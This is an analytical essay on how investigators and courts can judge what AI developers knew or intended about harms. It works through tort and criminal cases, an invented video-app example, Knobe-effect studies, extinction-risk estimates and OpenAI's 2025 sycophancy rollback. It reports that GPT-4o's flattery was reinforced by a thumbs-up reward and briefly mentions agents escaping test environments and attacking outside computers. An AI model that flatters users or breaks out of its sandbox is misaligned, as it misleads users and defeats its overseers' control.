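An investigator can also infer what people knew from what they were trying to do. CALI's *Intent*, a chapter of an American casebook on torts (wrongs for which the victim can sue), reprints a Louisiana case. In 1986 Michael Derouen was playing around at work when he pointed a cutting torch between the legs of a colleague, Eusebio Villa, and released gas from it. The gas ignited and burned Villa. Minutes earlier, another colleague had seen Derouen blow oxygen into Villa's face shield. That colleague said he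 had warned Derouen that it could ignite.

Derouen testified that he only wanted Villa's attention and did not intend him to feel the gas. The appeals court did not accept this. Villa was welding with his hood down and could not have heard the torch over the noise, so Derouen could get his attention only by making him feel it. Similarly, the product manager wanted people to watch for longer and knew that all the extra minutes came after midnight. She therefore knew that version B would keep people up after midnight, even if she now denies it. These facts do not show whether she knew about the sleep problem.

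### What they knew and what they should have known

Knowledge and recklessness depend on what the designers actually realised, and negligence depends on what a reasonable designer in their position would have realised. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that American courts judge carelessness by what the person knew or should have known at the time, to avoid hindsight bias. A study the company ran a month after release may show what it could have found out earlier, but not what it knew when it chose version B.

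When people deliberately avoid finding something out, American courts can treat this *wilful blindness* as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A manager who cancels a sleep study because she dreads the result may meet this test, but one who never thought of running a study does not, even if she may well have been negligent.

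Designers can also have a test result and still not know much. Suppose that 2% of the video app's users would have a serious sleep problem even with version A, so that the true figure with version B is 2.1%. The company assigns users to the two versions at random and surveys them. The table shows the results it should expect on average, with the usual 95% margin of error. (The 2% is invented, like the rest of the example.)

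| Users surveyed on each version | Cases with version A | Cases with version B | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 210 | 10 | ±39 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 | 1,000 | ±393 |

The smaller survey's result is compatible with version B harming anywhere from none to about 245,000 of the app's 50 million users, so an engineer who had seen only that survey would have had a weak suspicion of harm. The larger survey narrows the range to between about 30,000 and 70,000. With that result, an engineer could be practically certain that version B would harm tens of thousands of people, without knowing exactly how many.

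The statement "a survey linked version B to sleep problems" could describe anything from a hint to knowledge, so an investigator has to ask how big the survey was. A company with 50 million users could easily have run a large survey, which is relevant to what it *should* have known.

### A kind of harm and the path to it

Designers can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular output that will cause it. Abungu imagines a hospital that uses an AI agent to assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly gives a heart patient a low priority, and the patient dies. The developers could hardly have predicted the calculation that led to this, but they could easily have foreseen that a scheduling agent might rank a sick patient too low.

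In negligence cases, courts mostly consider kinds of harm when deciding whether someone was careless. Abungu takes an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

The path matters more at a later stage, when a court asks whether the carelessness was a *proximate cause* of the injury, meaning one close enough to justify liability. A claim can fail there because the type of injury was unforeseeable, because the injury came about through an unexpected chain of events, or because the victim was outside the area of foreseeable danger. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, which injured a woman some distance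 away. She lost her case because the majority thought nobody could reasonably have predicted harm to her, though they treated this as a question of whether the railway owed her a duty of care.

AI developers will probably argue that they could not foresee what an opaque system would do. The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee asks how a "reasonable person" could foresee an AI system's behavior if the people who built it cannot. Abungu, a research affiliate of the Institute for Law and AI, replies that opacity is a choice developers make. An engineer who defines a coffee machine by its inputs, water and beans, and its output, coffee, has decided to leave out where the beans come from. Similarly, developers who specify an objective and let training find the method have decided not to specify the method. They could use simpler models that people can follow, such as decision trees, but usually reject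 them as less accurate or harder to scale. They shouldn't then be able to escape liability on the grounds that nobody can follow the model they chose.

Abungu considers the objection that very complex systems are inherently unpredictable, and answers that using such a system is still a choice, especially for developers who ignore known risks. Another objection is that AI companies spend heavily on research into how their models work. Abungu thinks this research is mostly an attempt to repair a problem the companies created by putting performance first. A third objection is that the whole industry builds systems this way, but courts have long held that a common practice can be careless.

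The answer to the first objection is weaker than it looks. A decision tree cannot hold a conversation, so the maker of a chatbot had to choose between an opaque system and no chatbot. The maker still chose to release a product knowing that nobody could fully predict it. But this is an argument about who should bear the risk, and someone can accept it and still find that none of the designers foresaw the harm.

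Abungu proposes that American courts treat personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as a foreseeable category of harm when they decide whether an AI developer owed the victim a duty of care. Juries would still examine the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the carelessness was a proximate cause. Abungu also reports an objection from Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who doubt that liability for unforeseeable harms makes anyone more careful, because people can't take precautions against harms they can't anticipate.

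A category of harm is more useful for judging what designers foresaw if it is narrow enough that someone who had thought of it would have known what to do about it. "Some personal injury, somehow" is too broad, since every ladder maker foresees that. "Version B may give people a serious sleep problem" is narrow enough, because it suggests running a sleep study or adding a bedtime reminder. After the July escapes, so is "an agent may break out of its test environment and attack outside computers", even if no one could have guessed that one agent would, as the nonprofits' complaint alleges, try to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.

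### When practical certainty counts as intention

Stephen Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, who hit a hard surface and died of a fractured skull. Murder in English law requires an intention to kill or seriously injure, but the prosecution did not claim that Woollin wanted to do either. The courts therefore had to decide how much foresight was enough to find intention. The trial judge told the jury that it could infer intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury.

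In *R v Woollin* (1998) the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that this set the standard too low. If a defendant did not aim to cause death or serious injury, a jury may find that he intended it only if death or serious injury was a *virtual certainty*, barring unforeseen intervention, and he realized that it was. The Lords replaced Woollin's murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

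Under the rule, a jury may find intention but does not have to. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), in which two men had thrown a student, who could not swim, from a bridge into a river. The court added that the difference between permitting and requiring the finding would seldom matter. Because the finding is optional, a jury has at least some room to acquit a surgeon who is certain to injure a patient while saving them.

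American tort law has a similar rule. It appears in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, which also produced the Model Penal Code. Under section 1, reprinted by CALI, a person intends a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it or "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result". "Intentionally" therefore covers more in the Restatement than in the Code.

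Henderson and Twerski (2001), in *Intent and Recklessness in Tort*, think that tort law should treat a consequence as intended when a person was sure their act would cause it, even if they didn't want it. They consider someone who is sure that an act will have two consequences, wants one and bitterly regrets the other, but goes ahead because the benefit outweighs the regret. They argue that, given the options available, this person prefers causing both consequences to causing neither. They accept that philosophers disagree about whether this is intention.

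Henderson and Twerski would also replace "knowing" with "believing". They see no reason to excuse a person who sincerely believes an act will hurt someone just because the belief is unreasonable, since that person can choose not to do it. Under their wording, the test depends on how sure the designers were, even if they had poor grounds for it.

An investigator also has to know which consequence must be certain. Villa sued for battery, which requires an intention to make harmful or offensive contact. Derouen could be liable without expecting the burns, as long as he wanted the gas to touch Villa or was substantially certain that it would. The jury apparently misunderstood this and found for Derouen, but the appeals court reversed the verdict and ordered him and his insurer to pay $174,307.

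### Builders and knife makers

Taken literally, the Restatement's rule would make almost every large manufacturer an intentional wrongdoer. A company that sells millions of kitchen knives is certain that some of its customers will cut themselves. A developer who builds a skyscraper can be nearly as sure that some workers will get hurt.

The drafters did not want this result, so comment e to section 1 would limit the rule to cases where people know they will harm a particular victim, or someone in a small group of potential victims in one area. The case for calling a harm intended weakens as the victims get harder to identify, the period longer and the chain of causes more complicated. The knife maker and the builder do not intend the injuries, even though they know injuries will happen.

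Kenneth Simons, an American law professor, largely defends this distinction in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He separates *statistical knowledge*, which is knowing that an activity will harm some people, from *individualised knowledge*, which is knowing that an act will harm a specific person. He argues by comparing imaginary builders. The version below keeps his contrast but uses invented figures.

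One builder takes all the normal precautions on a large project and expects, from the industry's accident records, that about three workers will be seriously injured. Another sets off an explosion although she can see a worker standing where the rock will fall. Both are confident that someone will get hurt, and the first may injure more people. Yet most of us would let the first carry on and would want the police to arrest the second.

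According to Simons, a person's similar acts are no more culpable added together than they are individually. Suppose a thousand small firms each build one house, with a 3% chance of a serious injury on each site. No firm is close to certain of injuring anyone, and if they are all careful, none has done wrong. Now suppose one large firm builds all thousand houses with the same care. It expects 30 injuries and is practically certain of at least one. It would be strange if that near-certainty made the large firm an intentional wrongdoer, since each worker faces the same risk as before. The firm could also avoid the charge by splitting into a thousand companies, which wouldn't make anyone safer.

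Simons also objects to punishing firms for studying their risks. A firm with good accident records can predict its injuries, while one that keeps no records can truthfully say it didn't foresee them. If statistical knowledge counted as intention, the firm with good records would be guilty of the more serious wrong, and its lawyers would advise it to stop keeping them. An AI company would have the same reason not to study how its product affects people's sleep.

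Statistical victims are real people, but the seriousness of a harm has no bearing on whether anyone intended it. The injuries of the workers in the accident forecast are no milder because nobody knew beforehand who would be hurt. Rare harms can be serious too. Hilbert argues in the context of AI that absolute numbers matter more in law than percentages, and that even a single case matters. His example is treason, which has led to fewer than forty American prosecutions in more than two centuries and which nobody dismisses as too rare to worry about.

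Suppose a company learns that one bottle in a batch of 1,000 contains a lethal poison, can't tell which, and sells them all. The victim is as anonymous as any injured construction worker, and each customer's risk is only 1 in 1,000, but few people would excuse the company because its knowledge was merely statistical. So anonymity can't be the whole reason the careful builder is innocent. It also matters that her project is worthwhile, that she has done what she reasonably can to prevent accidents, and that her workers have some idea of the danger.

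Simons's principle can account for this. It would be wrong to sell someone even one bottle with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them when throwing it away costs almost nothing, so the company was at fault from the first sale, regardless of how many it sold. Under the principle, a company isn't excused just because its victims are statistical. The investigator should ask whether the company was entitled to impose the risk on each person.

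### One user in 1,000, or 50,000 people

Version B gives each user of the video app a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious sleep problem. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of n users develops one is 1 − 0.999^n.

| Users of version B | Average number who develop the problem | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
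| 50 million | 50,000 | Practically 100% |

Long before the app became a mass product, a designer who knew the rate could be practically certain of harming someone. Under the literal wording of section 1 and Ashton's threshold for oblique intention, that designer intended to give some users a serious sleep problem. Under comment e, the designer probably did not intend this, because the victims are scattered among 50 million people and the harm develops over time.

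The exception looks right about the word "intended", since the designers' attitude doesn't change between the thousandth user and the ten-thousandth. But the app's company can't rely on all of the builder's defence. It exposed each user to the risk to earn an extra 0.4 units a day from them. Nobody told the users about the risk or paid them for taking it, and they could have kept using version A. If doing this to one user was unjustifiable, and the designers knew the rate, they were reckless towards that user and all the others.

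We can also expect more care from a large company, which has less excuse for not knowing its system's effects. A survey of two million people would be far too expensive for an app with a few thousand users, but it costs almost nothing per user when there are 50 million.

The risk may also vary between users, even though it averages 1 in 1,000. Suppose that 40,000 of the 50,000 cases come from a group of 200,000 people who already watched late into the night. Each of them faces a risk of 1 in 5, while the risk for everyone else is about 1 in 5,000. A recommender system that tracks viewing habits may have the data needed to find this group. If the designers found it and kept sending these people late-night videos, they would be much closer to the builder who can see the worker standing below the rock.

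### OpenAI's 0.07%

OpenAI has published a figure of similar size for ChatGPT. It estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert multiplies these rates by 900 million weekly users and 20 billion messages to get 630,000 people and 2 million messages a week.

Hilbert presents the figure in a discussion of how AI systems fail, but it counts people whose conversations show signs of a condition, and some of them would have had the condition even if they had never used a chatbot. The figure is therefore **not a rate of harm caused**. ChatGPT may have made some people worse, helped others and made no difference to the rest. The video app's 1 in 1,000 counts only the people who would have been well with version A. To find a comparable number for ChatGPT, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

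Many of the same people may show signs week after week, so multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total. Detection errors also matter a lot when a condition is rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged just 1 healthy user in 5,000, it would produce about 180,000 false cases a week, more than a quarter of the 630,000.

The estimate is still good evidence of foresight. OpenAI knows that a very large number of people who may be psychotic or manic talk to its product every week, so it can foresee that some of them will get a reply that makes things worse. That is reason to ask whether its precautions were adequate, but it does not establish how many people ChatGPT harms, or that OpenAI was certain of harming them. OpenAI also chose to make and publish the estimate, and if courts treated it as an admission of intent, other companies would learn not to make one.

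### Designers who put a number on catastrophe

Some of the people who build AI think it might kill everyone. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research into making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) that Hubinger personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10%, although he judged current models to be low-risk.

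The four nonprofits cite similar warnings in their suit of 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that things will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and they cite a Google DeepMind paper that mentions harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

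Amodei's phrase could cover disasters that fall well short of extinction, Altman was speaking more than a decade ago, and the DeepMind passage describes what could happen but not how likely it is. Still, the statements show that people at the top of these companies had thought about this kind of harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs also allege that the companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions". If so, the companies knew about a danger, but alleging this is hardly accusing them of meaning to cause a catastrophe.

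A risk of 10% or 25% is far below practical certainty. The Lords in *Woollin* rejected "substantial risk" as a test of intention, and someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks the harm probably won't happen. The comparison with the video app is odd, though. The table uses a world population of 8 billion.

| | Chance that the harm happens to anyone | Average number of victims |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep problems from version B | Practically 100% | 50,000 |
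| A 10% risk of human extinction | 10% | 800 million |

The app's designers can be practically certain of doing harm because they impose a small, separate risk on each of many people. The chance of extinction stays at 10% however many people are at risk, because extinction would happen to everyone or to nobody. Whether harm is practically certain therefore depends on how the risk is spread, and is a very poor guide to how bad the risk is.

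An overall estimate can also hide a belief that would amount to oblique intention, because Ashton's definition includes harms that are almost certain *if the plan succeeds*. One designer who says "10%" might think the project will almost certainly succeed and then carry a 10% risk of disaster. Another might think it has only a 10% chance of success, but that success would kill everyone. An investigator should therefore ask designers how likely a catastrophe is if they build what they are trying to build. Most would presumably answer that they are trying to build something safe, so a catastrophe would mean they had failed.

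Recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, is the more serious charge. Someone who has publicly estimated the risk can't claim to be unaware of it. A risk of about 17% is clearly substantial, since it is the risk a person takes by putting one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spinning the cylinder, pointing it at a stranger and pulling the trigger. Under the Model Penal Code, killing someone through recklessness that shows extreme indifference to human life is murder.

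It is much harder to settle whether the risk is unjustifiable. Developers can argue that AI will bring enormous benefits and that, if they stopped, less careful rivals would carry on. Hubinger's figure also covers a decade of AI in general, not one company's next model. To judge a single company, an investigator would need to compare the risk with and without its work. If its leaders believe that the risk is 10% if they continue and 12% if they stop, they think they are making people safer. If they instead believe that the risk would be 9% without them, they are knowingly adding one percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths.

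Any company can say its rivals are worse, so this defence needs evidence, such as what rivals did when the company held a model back. It also matters that the people at risk did not agree to the risk and that nobody could compensate them afterwards. The complaint cites a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Even if a company was justified in building a dangerous system, it would be reckless to skip a cheap test that might have shown the system was about to escape.

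## Deciding whether a known side effect that was kept counts as intended

Suppose the video app's product manager finally reads the engineer's survey and learns that version B is giving 50,000 people a serious sleep problem. She tells the board, and the company leaves version B running. The company did not intend the sleep problem when it chose version B. But it now knows about the harm and could end it tomorrow by going back to version A, so many people would say it intends the harm from now on.

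### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The British management consultant Stafford Beer wrote in *What is cybernetics?* (2002) that the purpose of a system is what it does. He thought this was a better place to start than people's good intentions, and he saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do.

Applied to an AI system, the argument is roughly that the company measured what each of several versions did and chose to keep all of version B, including its effect on sleep. It makes that choice again every day that it looks at the figures and changes nothing. It is hard to see how an effect can be unintended if someone chose it over the alternatives and then kept it.

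Some philosophers of biology define *function* in a way that seems to support this. They say a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that explains why it still exists. Animals survived because their hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function, and nobody had to intend it. If the same is true of products, an investigator can find out what a feature is for by looking at why the company kept it. That would make the investigation easier, because companies usually record their test results, while people's motives leave fewer traces.

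Every heart that evolution kept also thumped, but thumping isn't what hearts are for, because it did nothing to keep their owners alive. The philosopher Elliott Sober explains the difference with a child's toy that has several layers of holes, each with smaller holes than the one above. If someone shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. The smallest balls happen to be green, so the toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small.

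The sleep problem is like the green paint, because the company selected version B for its revenue and the sleep problem came with it. If anything, the problem counted against version B with anyone who knew about it. So under an account of function based on selection, a known effect is a purpose only if it led the company to keep the feature.

Selection can also favour an effect that nobody intends. Suppose the app automatically tests different thumbnails and keeps the ones that people click on most. It may end up with thumbnails that frighten small children, because frightened children click on them. Frightening children would then be the thumbnails' function in the biological sense, although nobody had thought of it. Staff would be using it as a means only once they worked out why the thumbnails got so many clicks and left them up for that reason.

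Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in 2025 against Beer's slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does. Taken literally, it implies that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients and the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital is trying to cure everyone and can't. The buses are a better comparison with version B, because the people who run them presumably know about the carbon dioxide and run them anyway, though not in order to produce it.

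Many readers defended the slogan. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), the most popular defence was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and people don't change it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agreed that we should consider this but still objected to the slogan, and he seems right on both counts. Someone who notices that a company has left a fault unfixed for three years has good reason to ask who benefits from it, but still has to find out whether anyone does.

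Beer may not have meant the slogan entirely literally either. He lived forty miles from a mainline railway station, and once concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail. He accepted that examples like this might be absurd, but thought they supported the idea that observers attribute purposes to systems. If so, a system's purpose in Beer's sense depends on who is looking at it, and doesn't help much in finding out what its designers wanted.

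Designers can knowingly accept a side effect without making it part of their purpose. A better argument for the opposite view is that designers weigh side effects along with the benefits and decide that the whole package is worth having, so both are equally part of the purpose. Designers do weigh them together, but someone who pays $30 for a book also weighs the price against the pleasure of reading it. She isn't trying to get rid of $30, since she would be delighted to get the book for free.

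### Would the designers remove the harm for free?

We can ask a similar question about a harmful side effect. If the designers had a free switch that removed the harm and changed nothing else except the harm's own effects, would they press it?

One way to judge whether someone intended a known effect is to consider whether they would remove it if they could. The people who run New York's buses would surely press a switch that removed the buses' carbon dioxide emissions, so they are only putting up with them. Terror Bomber, who kills children in order to terrorise their country, would refuse to press a switch that saved the children, because there would then be no terror. The switch must also remove the effects of the harm. If it saved the children but left the country just as terrified, even Terror Bomber might press it, and we would wrongly conclude that he had not intended their deaths.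 The formal definitions of intention depend instead on what someone would do if an outcome were guaranteed. Lawyers sometimes use an idea similar to the switch test when they ask whether someone acted "because of" an effect or only "in spite of" it.

Some designers would not care whether the harm occurred. They aren't aiming at it, but not caring whether 50,000 people can sleep is still bad.

Any company in trouble over a harmful side effect will say that it would have removed it if doing so cost nothing, so an investigator needs to know what the company did when it had a similar choice. For example, an employee may have suggested a small fix, or a competitor may have shown that one works. The cheaper the fix the company turned down, the harder it is to believe that it kept the side effect because of cost.

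The fix also has to reduce the harm without reducing what the company openly wants. If the video app's managers reject a bedtime reminder that would protect people's sleep only by getting them to stop watching, they may just be protecting the viewing figures. Rejecting a warmer screen colour that helped people fall asleep afterwards and made no difference to how long they watched would be much more suspicious.

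### Version C

Real fixes usually involve a tradeoff. Suppose the app's engineers build version C, which halves the number of serious sleep problems but yields 0.1 units less per user per day than version B.

| | Version B | Version C | Version A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield per user per day | 6.4 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| People with a serious sleep problem because of the version | 50,000 | 25,000 | None |
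| Daily cost of moving here from the version on the left | | 5 million | 15 million |
| Daily cost for each extra person spared | | 200 | 600 |

If the company refuses version C, it saves 5 million units a day and leaves 25,000 people with a serious sleep problem they would not otherwise have. The saving is 200 units a day per affected person, about what the company makes from 31 users.

If the decision-makers knew the figures and had no other reason to refuse, their refusal shows that they minded one person's sleep problem less than losing 200 units a day. If they had adopted version C but refused to go all the way back to version A, an investigator could infer that they minded one person's sleep problem as much as losing somewhere between 200 and 600 units a day.

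If a company refuses to remove a known side effect, it didn't mind the effect enough to change it, but it may have minded a little, not at all, or even wanted the effect. The four companies below have different attitudes to one person's sleep problem.

| Attitude to one person's sleep problem, per day | Adopts version C? | Presses the free switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Minds it as much as losing 300 units | Yes | Yes |
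| Minds it as much as losing 100 units | No | Yes |
| Does not mind it | No | Might or might not |
| Earns 100 units from it | No | No |

Three of these companies refuse version C, but only the one that earns money from the sleep problem wants people to have that problem. The company that minds the harm as much as losing 100 units would prefer everyone to sleep well, but it values the 5 million units more. Its refusal shows how little weight it gave the harm, and an investigator would be wrong to take the refusal as proof that it wanted the harm.

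Suppose the company that earns 100 units from each sufferer is the one that also sells sleeping tablets, and the tablets bring in 0.1 units per user. Those sales were only a bonus when it chose version B, so it did not intend the sleep problem then. But if someone now offers it the free switch and it refuses because it wants to keep selling tablets, the sleep problem has become a means to those sales. People can therefore come to intend an effect that began as a side effect, so an investigator should ask what they intended each time they decided to keep the system running, as well as when they released it.

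The difference between the companies affects what it would take to make them stop, though it may not matter to someone whose sleep version B has ruined. Suppose a regulator charges a daily fee for each sufferer. The company that already minds the harm as much as losing 100 units will adopt version C once the fee passes 100. The indifferent company will switch once it passes 200, and the tablet seller once it passes 300.

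The price of avoiding the side effect also matters. If version C had cost a million units a day for each person spared, even a conscientious company might have refused it and spent the money on something that helped more people. The board also can't have refused version C if it never heard of it. If the engineer built it and nobody put it on the agenda, the board's inaction shows nothing about how much it minded the side effect, although someone should find out why version C never reached the board.

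### Knobe's chairman

Most people do not use the word "intentionally" the way this test suggests. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman. The vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment.

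Knobe randomly assigned people to read either this story or one in which the programme helps the environment and the chairman doesn't care about that. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally. Yet the chairman seems to have the same attitude in both stories. By his own account, he would not care whether anyone pressed the free switch, so he wasn't aiming at either effect.

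Knobe found the same pattern with a story that did not involve a company or the environment. He told 42 people about a lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill and says he doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the lieutenant knew this would put them in the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When he knew it would take them out of the line of fire, 30% said he took them out intentionally.

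Across the two experiments, people gave the man in the story an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the effect was bad, but only 1.4 for praise when it was good. The more blame or praise people gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional. Knobe suggested that this difference between blame and praise may explain why people use the word "intentional" differently for bad and good effects.

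Others have found the same result many times. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two successful repeats of the study. One of them, Many Labs 2, found a somewhat larger effect than Knobe did.

The best evidence about the general public comes from *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026), in which 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population read the chairman's story. Of those who read about the harm, 90.5% called it intentional, while only 7.5% of those who read about the benefit called that intentional. Managers were even more likely than other people to call the harm intentional. The Knobe effect was weaker, though still large, among first-generation immigrants. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues treat these differences between groups as suggestions for further research.

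Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, gave 16 stories to 416 Iranian university students and could not reproduce the Knobe effect. Only 26 students read each story, but that should have been enough to reveal a gap as wide as Knobe's. The stories or the students therefore probably differed from Knobe's in some way that affected the result.

### A mistake, or what the word means?

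People may be making a mistake by letting their disapproval of the chairman affect their answer to a factual question about his mind. *The Dual Process model*, a study of how mental load affects these judgments, takes this view. It treats "he harmed it intentionally" as an intuitive but illogical answer, because the chairman did not intend the harm. But this assumes that people can do something intentionally only if they intend it, which is the point in dispute. Bratman, for one, thinks that people can do something intentionally without intending it.

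Researchers disagree about whether emotion leads people to call harmful side effects intentional. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* argues from behavioural and neural evidence that it does, and that a sense of what is statistically normal leads people to deny that beneficial side effects are intentional. The subtitle of *Cold Side-Effect Effect* states that affect does not mediate the influence of morality on these judgments.

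Another explanation is that people don't want to seem to excuse the chairman. "He didn't do it intentionally" sounds like a defence, so they avoid saying it even if they believe it. This is plausible, but when experimenters give people another way to condemn him, most still say he harmed the environment intentionally.

Kirfel and Phillips (2022) mention Edouard Machery's trade-off explanation, which is that people regard a harm as a cost the chairman chose to pay for his profit, and think of paying a cost as intentional. They don't think this about a free benefit. In one of his examples, a man wants the largest smoothie in the shop and says he doesn't care that it now costs a dollar more. Most people say that he paid the extra dollar intentionally, which is hard to explain if the effect is all about blame, since there is nothing immoral about paying it. So ordinary speakers may also accept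 that the book buyer paid $30 intentionally, while agreeing that losing $30 was not her aim.

Knobe is the best-known defender of the view that moral judgment is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. On this view, people who call the harm intentional are using the word correctly. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues say the debate is far from settled and doubt that a single explanation is true of everyone.

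People may also be answering a different question in each case. There is evidence that when the effect is bad, they take "Did he do it intentionally?" to be mainly about whether he knew it would happen, and that when the effect is good, they take it to be about whether he wanted it. Fewer people call the harm intentional if the story doesn't say that the chairman knew about it beforehand. On this reading, the people in the park were right both times, because the chairman knew he would harm the environment and didn't want to help it.

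This last explanation is the most useful for an investigator, even if it is incomplete. A witness who says that the video app's company "intentionally" ruined people's sleep may only mean that it knew about the harm and carried on. It is safer to ask whether the company knew about the harm and whether it was trying to cause it, without using the word "intentionally". People can also condemn a harm without calling it intentional. In the German study, those who said that the chairman had not intentionally harmed the environment still rated his blame at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6.

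A language model that an investigator asks to assess the evidence may, like people, judge bad side effects as more intentional than good ones. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment in which models rated how intentional the side effects were in 80 scenarios. The models gave good and bad effects similar ratings after their first stage of training, but rated the bad effects as clearly more intentional after further training.

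### Blame when an algorithm does the harm

Knobe's chairman makes the decision himself and says he doesn't care. Companies that use AI often leave the decision to a system, and this seems to make people more forgiving. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies about companies that discriminated against women in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had, and less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The main reason was that they didn't think of the algorithm as prejudiced.

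The motive that matters belongs to the people who keep using an algorithm, who can know what it does even if the algorithm itself lacks prejudice. The maker of the biased health algorithm confirmed the problem and helped to correct it. If the company had kept the algorithm unchanged, it would have been much more to blame, even though the algorithm would have been no more prejudiced than before.

Other studies measure how people divide blame. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants read about an AI system that rejected a woman for a job as a software developer. In one version the system gave no reason, in another its stated reason was her lack of experience, and in a third it was that she was a woman. Participants then rated how much they blamed the system, its developer and the company. Across the research, people blamed the humans more when they thought a decision was unfair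 or harmful, but this made little difference to how much they blamed the machine.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people generally blame AI agents about as much as they blame humans or corporations. The one odd exception was that people blamed an AI agent less, and thought it had known less, when it caused harm than when it took the same risk and caused none. Stuart and Kneer suspect this has something to do with avoiding responsibility gaps.

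One callous email may therefore make an investigator too ready to believe that the company wanted the harm. But if nobody at the company wrote anything callous, and a system made all the decisions, the investigator may be too lenient about a harm that the company knew about and kept.

### The flattering chatbot

OpenAI had to make this kind of decision in April 2025 about an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The company had several candidate versions and gave some of them to a small number of users to compare how people responded. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

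OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says, however, that some of the company's own testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It had to choose between the good results and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update because users had liked it. It now says this was the wrong decision.

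The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, some people at OpenAI knew before the release that HH was sycophantic. An investigator would want to know when the messages were written and whether anyone who decided to release HH had read them.

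The flattery came at least partly from a reward OpenAI had added to training, based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. So training selected for flattery because users rewarded it, much as the imaginary thumbnails came to frighten children. This gave the flattery a function in the biological sense, but that does not mean anyone at OpenAI intended it.

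Whether flattery was a means for the people who chose HH depends on what they understood. They wanted users to like the model and return to it. If they realised that HH was popular because it flattered people, and chose it for that popularity, flattery was their means, just as late-night viewing was a means for the video app's company. Flattery was not their means if they knew only that users liked HH and that some colleagues had doubts. The published evidence fits this second case better, since staff seem to have connected HH's popularity to its flattery only afterwards, when they examined its training.

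OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should, and began to withdraw it on Monday. The update brought people back more often, so withdrawing it is some evidence that OpenAI did not want flattery on that scale. The evidence would be stronger if users had not already been mocking the model in public, because by then keeping the update would also have hurt the company.

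OpenAI's next decision is closer to the refusal of version C. It went back to GG, the version it had released in March, which it described as having more balanced responses. But Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. Going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding, so OpenAI kept some flattery that it knew about in order to keep those improvements.

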